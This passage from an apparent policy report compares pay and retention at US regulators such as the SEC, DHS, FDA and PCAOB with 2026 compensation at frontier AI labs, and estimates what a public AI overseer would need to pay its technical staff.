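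The improvement was expensive, even on a generous assumption. The SEC had about 3,000 employees in 2002. If parity had caused the whole fall from 15% to 7.5%, and the fall had applied to all staff, parity would have prevented about 225 departures a year. At $76 million a year, that is nearly $340,000 for each departure prevented. This overstates the cost of retention alone, because the money also helped with recruitment and morale, but parity probably prevented well under 225 departures a year, which would raise the cost of each.

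### Recruitment and supervision at the SEC

Low pay had hurt the SEC's recruitment. In autumn 2001 its recruiters interviewed almost 500 law students and considered about a third of them highly attractive candidates. Around half declined a second interview, and more people refused job offers than accepted them. Advertisements for accountants often drew fewer than ten applicants.

Pay parity did not quickly solve the SEC's hiring problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress raised the agency's budget by 45% for 2003, mostly to hire 842 more people. Government Executive's *SEC to return part of its 2003 appropriations* (2003) reported that the SEC could not hire them fast enough and returned $103 million. The budget had arrived five months into the fiscal year, and the normal competitive hiring process was slow. When Congress relaxed the hiring rules for accountants,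 economists and examiners in July 2003, the SEC could already offer higher salaries but had filled only a few of the new posts.

Even if an AI overseer can offer an acceptable salary, a good candidate with an offer from a frontier lab may not wait several months for the government to finish its paperwork.

Retention is plausibly linked to good supervision. At the start of 2000, 76% of SEC examiners had been there for less than three years. Companies told GAO that inexperienced examiners took longer and sometimes concentrated on procedural violations instead of serious ones. High turnover also delayed investigations and new rules, because unfinished work had to wait until someone else took it over. The SEC estimated that new employees were at most half as productive as experienced ones after one year and 80% as productive after two; many left soon afterwards.

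Officials hoped that pay parity would keep people for another year or two. The extra time matters because a new employee spends almost all of the first two years learning the job. Someone who stays for four years gives the agency two years of nearly full productivity.

It is much less clear whether the SEC's supervision improved after 2002. GAO's reports measured turnover and staff opinion, which don't show whether examiners found more fraud or judged companies more accurately. A larger budget would also make the effect of pay hard to isolate, because the SEC could inspect more companies just by hiring more inspectors.

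The survey evidence is mixed. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that SEC staff were much happier with their pay than when GAO surveyed them in 2001, but less happy with their immediate managers, communication from management and the appraisal system. The survey left out anyone hired in the previous three years, so it covered only people who had chosen to stay.

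The SEC managed its new pay system poorly in places. During the period GAO reviewed in 2007, it had no written standards for judging the work of staff below executive level. It also gave everyone a general 2.1% raise, including the few whose work it had rated unacceptable. An agency with flexible pay still needs managers who can recognise good work, and recognising it may be especially hard at a new AI overseer if its managers know less about the technology than their staff.

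### Technical staff at Homeland Security

The SEC mainly hires lawyers and accountants. The DHS Cybersecurity Talent Management System is closer to what an AI overseer would need, because it recruits technical specialists whom software companies also want. It replaces the General Schedule for the posts it covers and gives the department more freedom over job descriptions, salaries and benefits. FEDmanager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing* describes it as exempt from many of the usual federal rules on hiring and pay.

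Congress approved pay freedom for cyber staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) around 2014. The department planned to start using it in early 2020, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019). It did not start until November 2021, and then hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September 2022. A month before that deadline, it had hired about four people, according to Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022).

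Hiring sped up later. The department had hired about 80 people by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By June 2024 it had made 345 offers and hired 189 people, and three parts of the department were using the system. The first hire had taken six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. Hysen (2024), the department's chief information officer, told Congress that the system was among its most innovative and successful tools for attracting cybersecurity talent.

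For a department of DHS's size, 189 people is a small number after ten years, but 189 capable engineers would give an AI overseer a serious technical staff. The seven years DHS took to get its system running are more worrying, because AI models change a great deal in that time. An overseer would do better to borrow a working pay system from another agency than to design its own.

The hiring totals do not show how long the recruits stayed or whether they would have come for an ordinary federal salary. The DHS inspector general found that part of the money in a separate scheme to retain the department's cyber staff went to employees without mission-critical cybersecurity backgrounds, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. An agency that pays extra for a scarce skill wastes money if it cannot identify which employees have it.

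### Scientists at the FDA

The FDA reviews medicines and medical devices, so, like an AI overseer, it must judge technical evidence from the companies it regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 lets the FDA commissioner set salaries for scientific, technical and professional staff as high as the president's, which is $400,000 (21 U.S.C. § 379d-3a). That is more than twice the General Schedule's ceiling in 2026.

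The FDA first used the power in February 2018. By June 2019 it had added only about 40 to 50 people, according to Pink Sheet's *Cures Act Hiring Authority Expansion Could Help Recruitment Woes* (2019). Its use grew later. The FDA's medical centres took different approaches, according to a summary of GAO's findings by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The centre for drugs began with its most critical posts and later used the power as widely as it could. The smaller centre for biological products, such as vaccines, used it to hire and keep individual specialists, including cancer doctors, but worried about the cost of extending it to everyone.

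GAO reported that the power helped the FDA hire faster and offer higher salaries. This is useful evidence about recruitment, but it does not show that drug reviews became more accurate.

Federal News Network's *FDA developing alternative pay system to resolve recruitment, retention woes* reports that the FDA has also described its employees as very attractive to industry after two or more years, once the agency has trained them and they understand how regulation works. An AI overseer would probably have the same trouble keeping staff. The FDA's patchwork of pay powers had left some managers earning less than the people they supervised.

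Another part of the Cures Act allowed the FDA's parent department to pay senior scientists up to $400,000 and raised the maximum number of such posts from 500 to 2,000. More than three years later, the department had not used these powers, according to *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020).

### Who leaves, and what pay does to effort

Turnover figures count every departure equally, although losing an agency's best analyst may matter more than losing several average ones. Economists have studied this problem mainly in finance.

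*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay in finance with pay in the rest of the private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, people in finance earned about the same as others with similar education. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives earned 250% more. A regulator that matched the average financial firm's pay in 1990, then raised salaries only in line with pay outside finance, would have been paying about a third less than that firm by 2006. FIRREA's exemption came just as this gap began to open, so the bank regulators needed to keep raising pay to maintain their position relative to financial firms.

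A public employer may not have to match the whole pay premium. Philippon and Reshef attribute about half of its growth to riskier earnings, and people in secure government jobs do not need compensation for that risk. But their data cover the private labour market and do not show how many skilled people regulators lost as the pay gap grew.

In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) built a mathematical model in which workers of differing ability choose between jobs at a bank and a regulator. Some may accept lower pay as regulators because they enjoy public service or gain useful training. In the model, banks still end up with more skilled workers on average, and they tie pay more closely to performance. During a boom, banks draw the best people away from regulation, and misconduct increases. When Bond and Glode extended the model to cover a whole career, young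 regulators learned on the job and the best of them moved to banks mid-career.

The model fits the SEC's experience in the late 1990s and the FDA's complaint about losing trained staff. It also suggests that giving everyone an equal raise is a poor way to keep the strongest employees, because their outside offers rise the most in a boom. But the results follow from the model's assumptions, and Bond and Glode did not estimate how large a raise would keep a given person. AI labs in a boom may also differ from banks, since some researchers, for example, may care a great deal about working on the newest AI models.

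Pay can also affect how hard people work. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2021) found that SEC enforcement staff with stronger financial incentives to win promotion did more enforcement work. This suggests that the pay gaps between grades matter as well as the average salary. In expensive cities, the General Schedule's pay ceiling can remove the gaps between the top grades.

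The result concerns effort within one agency, so it does not show that raising everyone's salary would improve supervision. More enforcement is also not always better, because an employee who wants a promotion may prefer several easy cases to one difficult investigation of a large company.

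## Why did the US audit regulator's salaries become a political dispute?

The SEC won higher pay in January 2002. Six months later, Congress created another regulator with far more freedom over salaries.

Publicly traded companies in the United States must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write standards for these auditors, inspect their work and discipline them. Its staffing problem resembles an AI overseer's, because people who can judge a large audit can usually earn a lot by doing one. The PCAOB dealt with this by paying well. From 2009 to 2025 its chair earned $672,676 a year, 68% more than the president of the United States, and the other four members earned $546,891 each. In 2026 the chair's salary was cut by 52%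 and the other members' by 42%.

### A regulator outside the government

The Act, part of *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, makes the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation, not a federal agency. Its staff are not federal employees, so the General Schedule never applied to them. The SEC appoints its five members. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, which stops the profession from running its own regulator. Members may not take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed retirement payments.

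Congress also chose an unusual benchmark for PCAOB pay, the private sector. The bank regulators must try to keep their salaries comparable to one another's, but the PCAOB sets staff pay at a level "comparable to private sector" jobs in fields such as accounting and supervision. The clause covers the employees, accountants, attorneys and agents whom the PCAOB appoints. Read literally, it leaves out the five board members, whom the SEC appoints, and it does not specify who decides what is comparable. The members' salaries, which later caused the most trouble, therefore had the weakest legal protection.

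Most of the PCAOB's money comes from an annual "accounting support fee" on listed companies and on broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the 2026 fee in proportion to their market value, so a company that makes up 1% of the market pays about $2.8 million. Broker-dealers pay another $25.7 million in proportion to their capital. Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, and the support fee covers the rest of the budget. The large audit firms therefore can't weaken their inspector by threatening to withhold its main source of income.

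According to the U.S. Code, the audit regulator's fees are not public money, and Congress does not have to appropriate them. But the SEC must approve the regulator's budget and fee every year. The Federal Reserve Board needs no such approval to levy its assessment on the Reserve Banks.

Even the PCAOB's separation from government money is incomplete. The White House budget office has decided that the Budget Control Act of 2011, which imposes automatic cuts on federal spending, applies to the PCAOB. For 2026 the PCAOB has to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). It gets the money back a year later, so the cut mostly delays spending.

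### Eighteen years of objections

The PCAOB originally paid its members the same as members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules. In *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026), Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB, says this was because Congress had imagined experienced auditors running and staffing the organisation, and they were expensive to hire.

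In December 2007, Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, voted against a PCAOB budget that raised the chair's salary from $632,400 to $654,353 and the other members' from $515,000 to $532,000. He called the salaries "disproportionately high" and displayed a chart comparing them with pay at nonprofit organisations and government agencies, according to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025). Atkins lost the vote, and the salaries rose once more in 2009 before staying the same for 16 years. Consumer prices rose by about half in that time, which reduced the real value of the salaries by about a third before anyone cut them.

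In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB. The House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The bill would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year and ended the support fee. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, decided that the provision needed 60 votes, which it had no realistic chance of getting.

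Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that the SEC had set aside up to $100 million, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget, to take over the board's work. Critics doubted that the SEC could quickly rebuild the inspection programme or renegotiate dozens of agreements that let American inspectors work abroad.

By then Atkins was chair of the SEC and could do a lot without new legislation. He forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. On 23 July Atkins (2025), in *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process*, invited applications for all five seats and said that the SEC would consider members' pay when it reviewed the next budget.

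In October, the PCAOB offered to cut its members' salaries by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 26 November the SEC replied to the draft budget with what it calls a "passback" letter. The PCAOB's members voted unanimously for the much larger cuts on 19 December, and the SEC approved them on 22 January 2026. The SEC's order does not include the letter's contents, but the timing suggests that the SEC asked for a cut of more than 20%.

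| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's salary | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' salary | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |
| Total budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $375.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Staff at end of year | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5.4% |

The members' salaries had little effect on the size of the budget. Together they cost about $2.9 million in 2025, or 0.7% of the total, and cutting them accounted for about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million budget reduction. The fee fell by more than the budget did, probably in part because the PCAOB had unspent money from 2025.

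The budget also cut salaries for the highest-paid staff, though not for most employees. The PCAOB did not give the amounts, but Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) calls these salary cuts steep. Pay may change further, because the budget funds outside consultants to review the PCAOB's pay strategy, according to acting chair George Botic's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

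Staff remain expensive, with personnel costs of $272.9 million in the 2026 budget, or roughly $325,000 per employee. This presumably includes benefits and employer taxes, so the average salary is lower. At that rate, an AI overseer with 200 employees would need about $65 million a year for staff, before computing costs.

### The case against the salaries

In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) argued that lower pay was closer to "the ethos of public service" and described the support fee as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers. The description is fair, since a listed company cannot refuse to pay the fee and has no say in how much the PCAOB spends. That is a good reason for outside control of the budget, but the SEC cannot use it to work out what a chief inspector of auditors should earn.

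Atkins's argument about accountability is stronger. He repeated his 2007 warning about the SEC's duty to oversee the board members' salaries: "If we do not oversee those, nobody else can." Congress does not vote on the PCAOB's budget, and no single company pays enough of the fee to make campaigning against it worthwhile.

Two other SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had complained in 2024 about the growth of the PCAOB's budget. By their figures, reported in Ho (2025), *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*, the budget had risen 40% since 2020 while the SEC's rose 21%. It had also grown from 15.2% of the SEC's funding to 18.6%, although the PCAOB supervised only auditors and the SEC was responsible for some 40,000 companies and other organisations. Uyeda conceded that the SEC might be underfunded, but pointed out that Congress had set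 its funding and answered to voters for that decision.

These figures show that the PCAOB had grown, but they are weak evidence that its leaders were overpaid, because members' salaries did not rise in those years. Counting organisations is also a poor way to compare workloads, because inspecting one audit of a multinational bank may take more effort than supervising many small brokers.

Christina Ho, a PCAOB member who wanted a deeper cut, said in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that the organisation had underspent its budget by an average of over 7% a year since 2018. About 27% of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned what she called "traffic violations", such as failing to file required reports, and these brought in only 6% of the penalties. She also objected that the number of deputy general counsels had risen from one to three.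 The public gets little in return for paying private-sector salaries if the experts who earn them spend their time on late paperwork.

### The case for them

Kara Stein, another member, defended the salaries in remarks on the PCAOB's website, although she voted for the budget. She compared the PCAOB with FASB, the regional Federal Reserve Banks and FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. She argued that all of them set pay to attract and keep professionals, including their leaders. She warned that the PCAOB might struggle to retain staff and recruit good leaders, and that the results might not be visible for several years.

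Stein's list and Atkins's chart lead to opposite conclusions about the same salaries. The PCAOB's pay looks extravagant next to that of government agencies but fairly ordinary next to that of private regulators. Congress had settled on the private-sector comparison for staff, but had not clearly done so for the five board members.

The cost to investors was also small. Stein put the value of American listed shares at more than $67 trillion, so the PCAOB's 2026 budget is a little over $5 per $1 million of shares. This doesn't justify any particular salary, but a single large accounting fraud can cost investors more than the PCAOB spends in a decade, as Enron's did.

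Another argument for good salaries is that they help keep inspectors independent of the audit firms, because a well-paid inspector has less reason to worry about a future job at a firm under inspection. The support fee also protects independence by keeping those firms from controlling most of the regulator's budget.

Goelzer expected lower pay to put off people who mainly wanted the money, which he considered a benefit, but also some well-qualified people with a sincere interest in the work. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Auditor Oversight*, he thought senior professionals near retirement would still apply because they don't depend on the salary, as would less experienced people who already earn about that much. An AI overseer would get less from the senior professionals, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date faster than knowledge of audits.

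Goelzer also has the most convincing explanation of why high pay for members became hard to defend. Under the original Act, the SEC could remove a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and it became customary to replace the members whenever control of the SEC passed to the other party. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration did this. Members had begun as technical experts with secure terms but came to look like political appointees, so it was easier to argue that they should be paid accordingly.

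### Did high pay buy better inspections?

High pay seems to have helped the PCAOB keep people. It has over 500 inspectors, some with decades of experience, who each year examine 220 to 230 audit firms in more than 30 jurisdictions and commonly review over 900 audits. Goelzer says that few senior staff have chosen to leave. Goelzer also thought this low turnover had a drawback, because it left fewer openings for people with current expertise. Auditing changes slowly enough for the PCAOB to tolerate this, but an AI overseer probably could not.

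It is much harder to tell whether the inspections were better. The most common measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2023 the chair estimated it at about 40%. Peirce (2023), in *Twenty Years, Forty %*, used this figure to question how well the PCAOB was doing after twenty years. Williams had used rising deficiency rates to justify hiring more inspectors. When the rates fell in 2024 and 2025, Christina Ho argued that the PCAOB now needed fewer inspectors. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*, another member, Anthony Thompson, credited the staff for the improvement.

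A high deficiency rate can mean that auditors are careless or that inspectors are good at finding mistakes. The rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose. An AI overseer that counted the dangerous capabilities or security flaws it found would have the same problem, since a weak team might find none. Members' salaries were frozen while the deficiency rate rose and fell, so those changes can't show what effect the members' pay had.

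Stein also credits the PCAOB's staff with its inspections in China. After an agreement in August 2022, inspectors gained access to audits in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time, and they have since covered all the firms there that audit US-listed companies. This work took considerable skill. But as Stein acknowledges, the access came from a 2020 law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. High salaries would not have secured it without that threat.

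### What has happened since the cuts

The SEC filled the PCAOB's top posts at the lower salaries. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the accounting firm EY. Steven Laughton had been counsel to Christina Ho, Mark Calabria came from the White House budget office, and Kyle Hauptman came from the regulator of credit unions. Botic stayed on as a member. A retired partner and a former adviser fit Goelzer's prediction quite well, and none of the five left a highly paid private job to join. But the SEC chose the members partly for their views on regulation, so pay may have had little effect on who was appointed.

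There is less evidence about the staff. *PCAOB chief auditor to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, was due to leave in July after 17 years, but there is no evidence that pay was the reason. The PCAOB announced a fellowship in March to bring in experienced auditors and named two fellows in September, according to its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). Two fellows cannot replace the 47 posts that the budget removed, though they may bring recent knowledge of how audits are done.

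Inspections have continued, and Botic said the 2026 budget would keep them near recent levels. The latest reports on the six largest audit firms show better results (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), but they probably cover inspections from before the pay cuts. The PCAOB published these reports in August, whereas it published the 2025 reports in March. The replacement of almost the entire board could explain the delay as easily as lower pay could.

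Enforcement changed sooner and more sharply. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about auditing before Williams left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Over 98% of the $17.6 million in penalties from those cases came under Williams. The old salaries remained in force until the end of December, so lower pay cannot have caused the drop. The change of leadership is the more likely cause, which suggests that good salaries do little to keep a regulator active when the political leaders who oversee it want it to do less.

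In November 2026, the PCAOB adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, another 3% cut (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC must again approve the budget.

### Presidents, prime ministers and the power over money

Critics of public salaries often compare them with the head of government's because that comparison is easy to understand. In 2010 Britain's new coalition government began requiring Treasury approval for salaries under ministers' control that exceeded the prime minister's, then £142,500. That rule developed into the present approval threshold of £174,000. In the United States, the FDA has a special power to set scientists' pay, but only up to the president's salary.

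A head of government's salary is a poor guide to what a specialist should earn, for much the same reasons that a Federal Reserve governor's salary is. When politicians freeze their own pay to please voters, a limit based on that pay becomes stricter, even if nobody has decided that engineers or auditors should earn less. The British version at least requires someone to explain an unusually high salary.

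The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects borrowers and other customers of financial firms, had stronger legal protection for its salaries than the PCAOB. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires it to pay its staff at least as well as the Federal Reserve Board pays its own. The Federal Reserve also funds the bureau, up to a fixed limit, without an annual vote in Congress. Republicans had long objected to the bureau's salaries and independence. In July 2025, the final version of the budget bill that had threatened the PCAOB reduced the funding limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. The bill left the pay rule in place, but the bureau could draw only a little more than half as much money as before.

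Both bodies were exempt from the government's pay scale, but the exemption did not protect them from those who controlled their money. The SEC could halve the PCAOB's top salaries without any change to the Act, by refusing to approve a budget that contained the old ones. A legislature could make an AI overseer's pay harder to cut by tying it to a published salary survey or by approving budgets for several years at a time. Either measure would also weaken the kind of outside check on pay that Atkins was right to want.

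A cheaper precaution is to pay the leaders modestly from the start. The salaries of the PCAOB's five board members drew most of the criticism of its pay but made up less than 1% of its budget, and inspectors did most of the work that required scarce skills. An AI overseer could follow the Federal Reserve Board, where specialists can earn more than the chair.

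## How far apart are public pay and frontier-lab pay?

The chair of the PCAOB, the audit regulator, earned $672,676 a year when critics called the salary excessive. In the summer of 2026, the average Anthropic employee cost the company almost twice that. An AI overseer as free to set pay as the PCAOB once was would still offer far less than the labs.

The gap between public and frontier-lab pay depends on whom the public body wants to hire. A few famous researchers have had offers that no government could come close to matching, while a new graduate costs a small fraction of that. For experienced engineers, much of the gap comes from company shares, which a public body cannot offer.

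### What the labs pay

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that compensation from July to September came to $106,920 per employee a month, or about $1.28 million a year.

This average covers everyone, including sales and administrative staff, so technical staff probably earn more. It also seems to come from dividing the compensation bill by Anthropic's headcount at the end of September, which Nolan (2026) gives as 5,300 in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If the company was still growing, it had fewer people earlier in the quarter, and the true average was higher. But a compensation bill usually includes benefits and payroll taxes, which employees do not think of as pay.

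Most frontier-lab pay seems to be in shares. Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the adjusted operating margin at 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion before stock pay and certain charitable costs. The gap between that profit and the loss is about $3.1 billion. Matching employees' donations accounts for $2.0 billion of it, leaving roughly $1.1 billion for stock pay.

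If the $1.7 billion compensation bill includes those shares, as such bills normally do, the average employee was receiving shares worth about $830,000 a year. Salary, bonus and benefits cost about another $450,000. Even without the shares, an average Anthropic employee may cost more than the $400,000 salary that the US government can now pay in some special posts. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) describes these posts, which are limited to 400.

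OpenAI's figures are similar. Its stock pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, on top of salaries, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they listed on a stock market, which implies a typical figure of about $44,000. OpenAI's stock pay equaled 46.2% of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. Governments have long complained about losing software engineers to technology companies, but those companies offered much less stock than OpenAI does.

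Pay at AI companies varies widely with seniority, which averages don't show. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a government-funded AI laboratory partly because of the pay gap. According to its proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, people with new doctorates who join AI companies often receive twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Under the 2026 General Schedule ceiling of $197,200, that is about $394,000 for new doctorates and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. These estimates are lower than the Anthropic and OpenAI averages, perhaps because they cover AI companies in general and not only the few richest.

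The offers that make headlines have little bearing on what an ordinary technical team costs. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. That sum would pay 100 people $400,000 a year for 25 years, and no overseer could match it.

### Why shares matter more than salary

Lab employees usually receive shares or options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. Shares and options normally "vest" in instalments, often over four years, meaning the employee earns them by staying. Someone who resigns generally keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

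Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The company sold shares at $83 when it listed on 19 November 2026.

An engineer might hold 40,000 options at that average price, which is a small holding by Anthropic's standards. Each option is worth $83 minus $2.91, so if half have vested, the unvested half is worth about $1.6 million. If that half vests over the next two years, resigning would cost the engineer about $800,000 a year before tax, on top of the lost salary. The options may have looked like a modest bonus when Anthropic granted them.

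The pay gap is therefore widest for people who joined a lab some years ago, who often have the experience an overseer most wants. The company's accounts understate what these employees would give up, because accounting rules generally value an award at its grant date and ignore later rises in the share price. If some awards depended on the stock-market listing, the third-quarter accounts would also omit their cost, because a company records that expense only once the listing happens.

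News reports about the listing mostly described employees' total wealth, which is easy to confuse with pay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million each. Employees accumulated these holdings over up to five years, and most of the value came from the rising share price. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, only slightly more than half the workforce, held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. The typical holding was therefore probably around $10 million or less, far below the average.

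A stock market listing also changes when employees can afford to leave. Before a listing, they can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale to investors. Afterwards they can sell on the open market, though often not all at once. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Employees whose shares have mostly vested can then leave without much financial worry, but a higher share price gives those with large unvested awards more reason to stay.

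The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, so its employees may prefer to wait. OpenAI has also ended a six-month delay before new employees' shares begin to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*. This makes OpenAI more attractive to someone choosing between a lab and a public job. It also lets a recruit who dislikes the work leave within a few months and keep some shares.

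A company can pay its employees very well without spending much cash by giving them shares. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, but Nolan reports that it made $1.6 billion on an adjusted basis that excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Existing shareholders bear the cost of stock pay, because each then owns a smaller part of the company. An overseer has no shares to issue and must pay its staff entirely from its annual budget.

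### What 100 technical staff would cost

The table shows how much an overseer would spend each year to pay 100 technical staff the same amount, and how many people it could hire if it spent $10 million on pay alone.

| Yearly pay per person | Where the figure comes from | Cost of 100 people | People for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 | General Schedule ceiling, 2026 | $19.7 million | 50 |
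| $253,100 | Executive Schedule level I, 2026 | $25.3 million | 39 |
| $400,000 | Special US rate for some posts | $40 million | 25 |
| $1.28 million | Average cost of an Anthropic employee, 2026 | $128 million | 7 |
| $1.5 million | Average OpenAI stock pay, 2025 | $150 million | 6 |

The three public salaries leave out pensions, health insurance and employer taxes. If these added 30%, an employee with a $253,100 salary would cost about $329,000, and $10 million would pay for 30 people instead of 39. The PCAOB has budgeted a similar amount for 2026, about $325,000 per employee. Anthropic's figure probably includes these costs, and adding them to the public salary reduces the gap from five times to about four.

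On top of salaries, an overseer would have to pay for computing. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that experiments on existing models need millions of dollars' worth a year. Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions, but an overseer can test models without training one. It would also need people to run the computers, administrators, policy specialists and offices.

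The Federation's proposal also describes the Software Engineering Institute, a large technical organisation that operates on much less money. Carnegie Mellon University runs this research centre mainly for the US military, with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person including all costs, so the average salary must be well below the General Schedule's ceiling. The Federation credits the institute with deep expertise in developing AI systems, though its AI work focuses on defence rather than on testing frontier models in general. Its budget suggests that public money can support many capable engineers, but not that those engineers have recently trained a frontier model.

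An overseer also doesn't have to pay everyone the same. Paying twenty people $400,000 each and eighty people $200,000 each would cost $24 million, slightly less than paying a hundred people $253,100 each. Since the labs compete directly for only some of an overseer's staff, paying those few much more is probably a better use of the money than raising every salary, if managers can identify them.

Matching the labs would be expensive, but a government could afford it. The $150 million in the last row is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter and about two-fifths of the PCAOB's 2026 budget. A small fee on the labs could raise it. The harder problem is political, because each of those hundred employees would receive more than twice the salary that made the PCAOB's chair a target.

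### How much of the gap must an overseer close?

An overseer might not need to match lab pay if it could pay enough for good people to accept the difference. The next table shows what share of the gap between the General Schedule's $197,200 ceiling and lab pay each higher public salary would close.

| Competing offer | Gap above $197,200 | Closed by $253,100 | Closed by $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
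| New PhD at an AI company, about $394,000 | $197,000 | 28% | All |
| Senior researcher at an AI company, about $986,000 | $789,000 | 7% | 26% |
| Average Anthropic employee, about $1.28 million | $1.09 million | 5% | 19% |

A salary of $400,000 would make an overseer fully competitive for many people who have just finished a doctorate, but it would close very little of the pay gap for those with the most experience. Being able to pay up to $253,100 helps much less, even in hiring people at the start of their careers. An overseer with a $400,000 limit could therefore plan to hire people early and train them, but it would lose many of them once they became valuable to the labs.

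The youngest recruits are held back by their starting grade rather than by the pay ceiling. An AI engineer without a master's degree usually cannot enter the US government above grade GS-7, according to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It gives the example of a hypothetical graduate who can choose between $145,000 at a mid-sized technology firm and $55,000 at the Department of War. An exemption would let an overseer offer that graduate $120,000, which is well below any pay ceiling and unlikely to draw objections from legislators.

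Financial regulators have also paid much less than private employers. Around 2000, SEC staff often earned half as much as people in similar private jobs, by the agency's account, and many left. The Federal Reserve Board kept its experts, although its best-paid staff earned perhaps a quarter to a third as much as senior investment bankers. The size of the pay gap alone therefore does not determine how many people leave.

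At $400,000, an overseer's specialists would earn a little under a third of Anthropic's average, about the same ratio as between the Federal Reserve Board's top staff and senior bankers. This similarity makes the overseer's position look better than it is. The Board's ratio compares its best-paid people with senior bankers, while Anthropic's average includes junior employees and people outside research. The Board also competes mainly with universities and other central banks, whereas an overseer's machine-learning engineers could move straight to a lab. The comparison with the Federal Reserve is probably fairer for measurement specialists and policy analysts.

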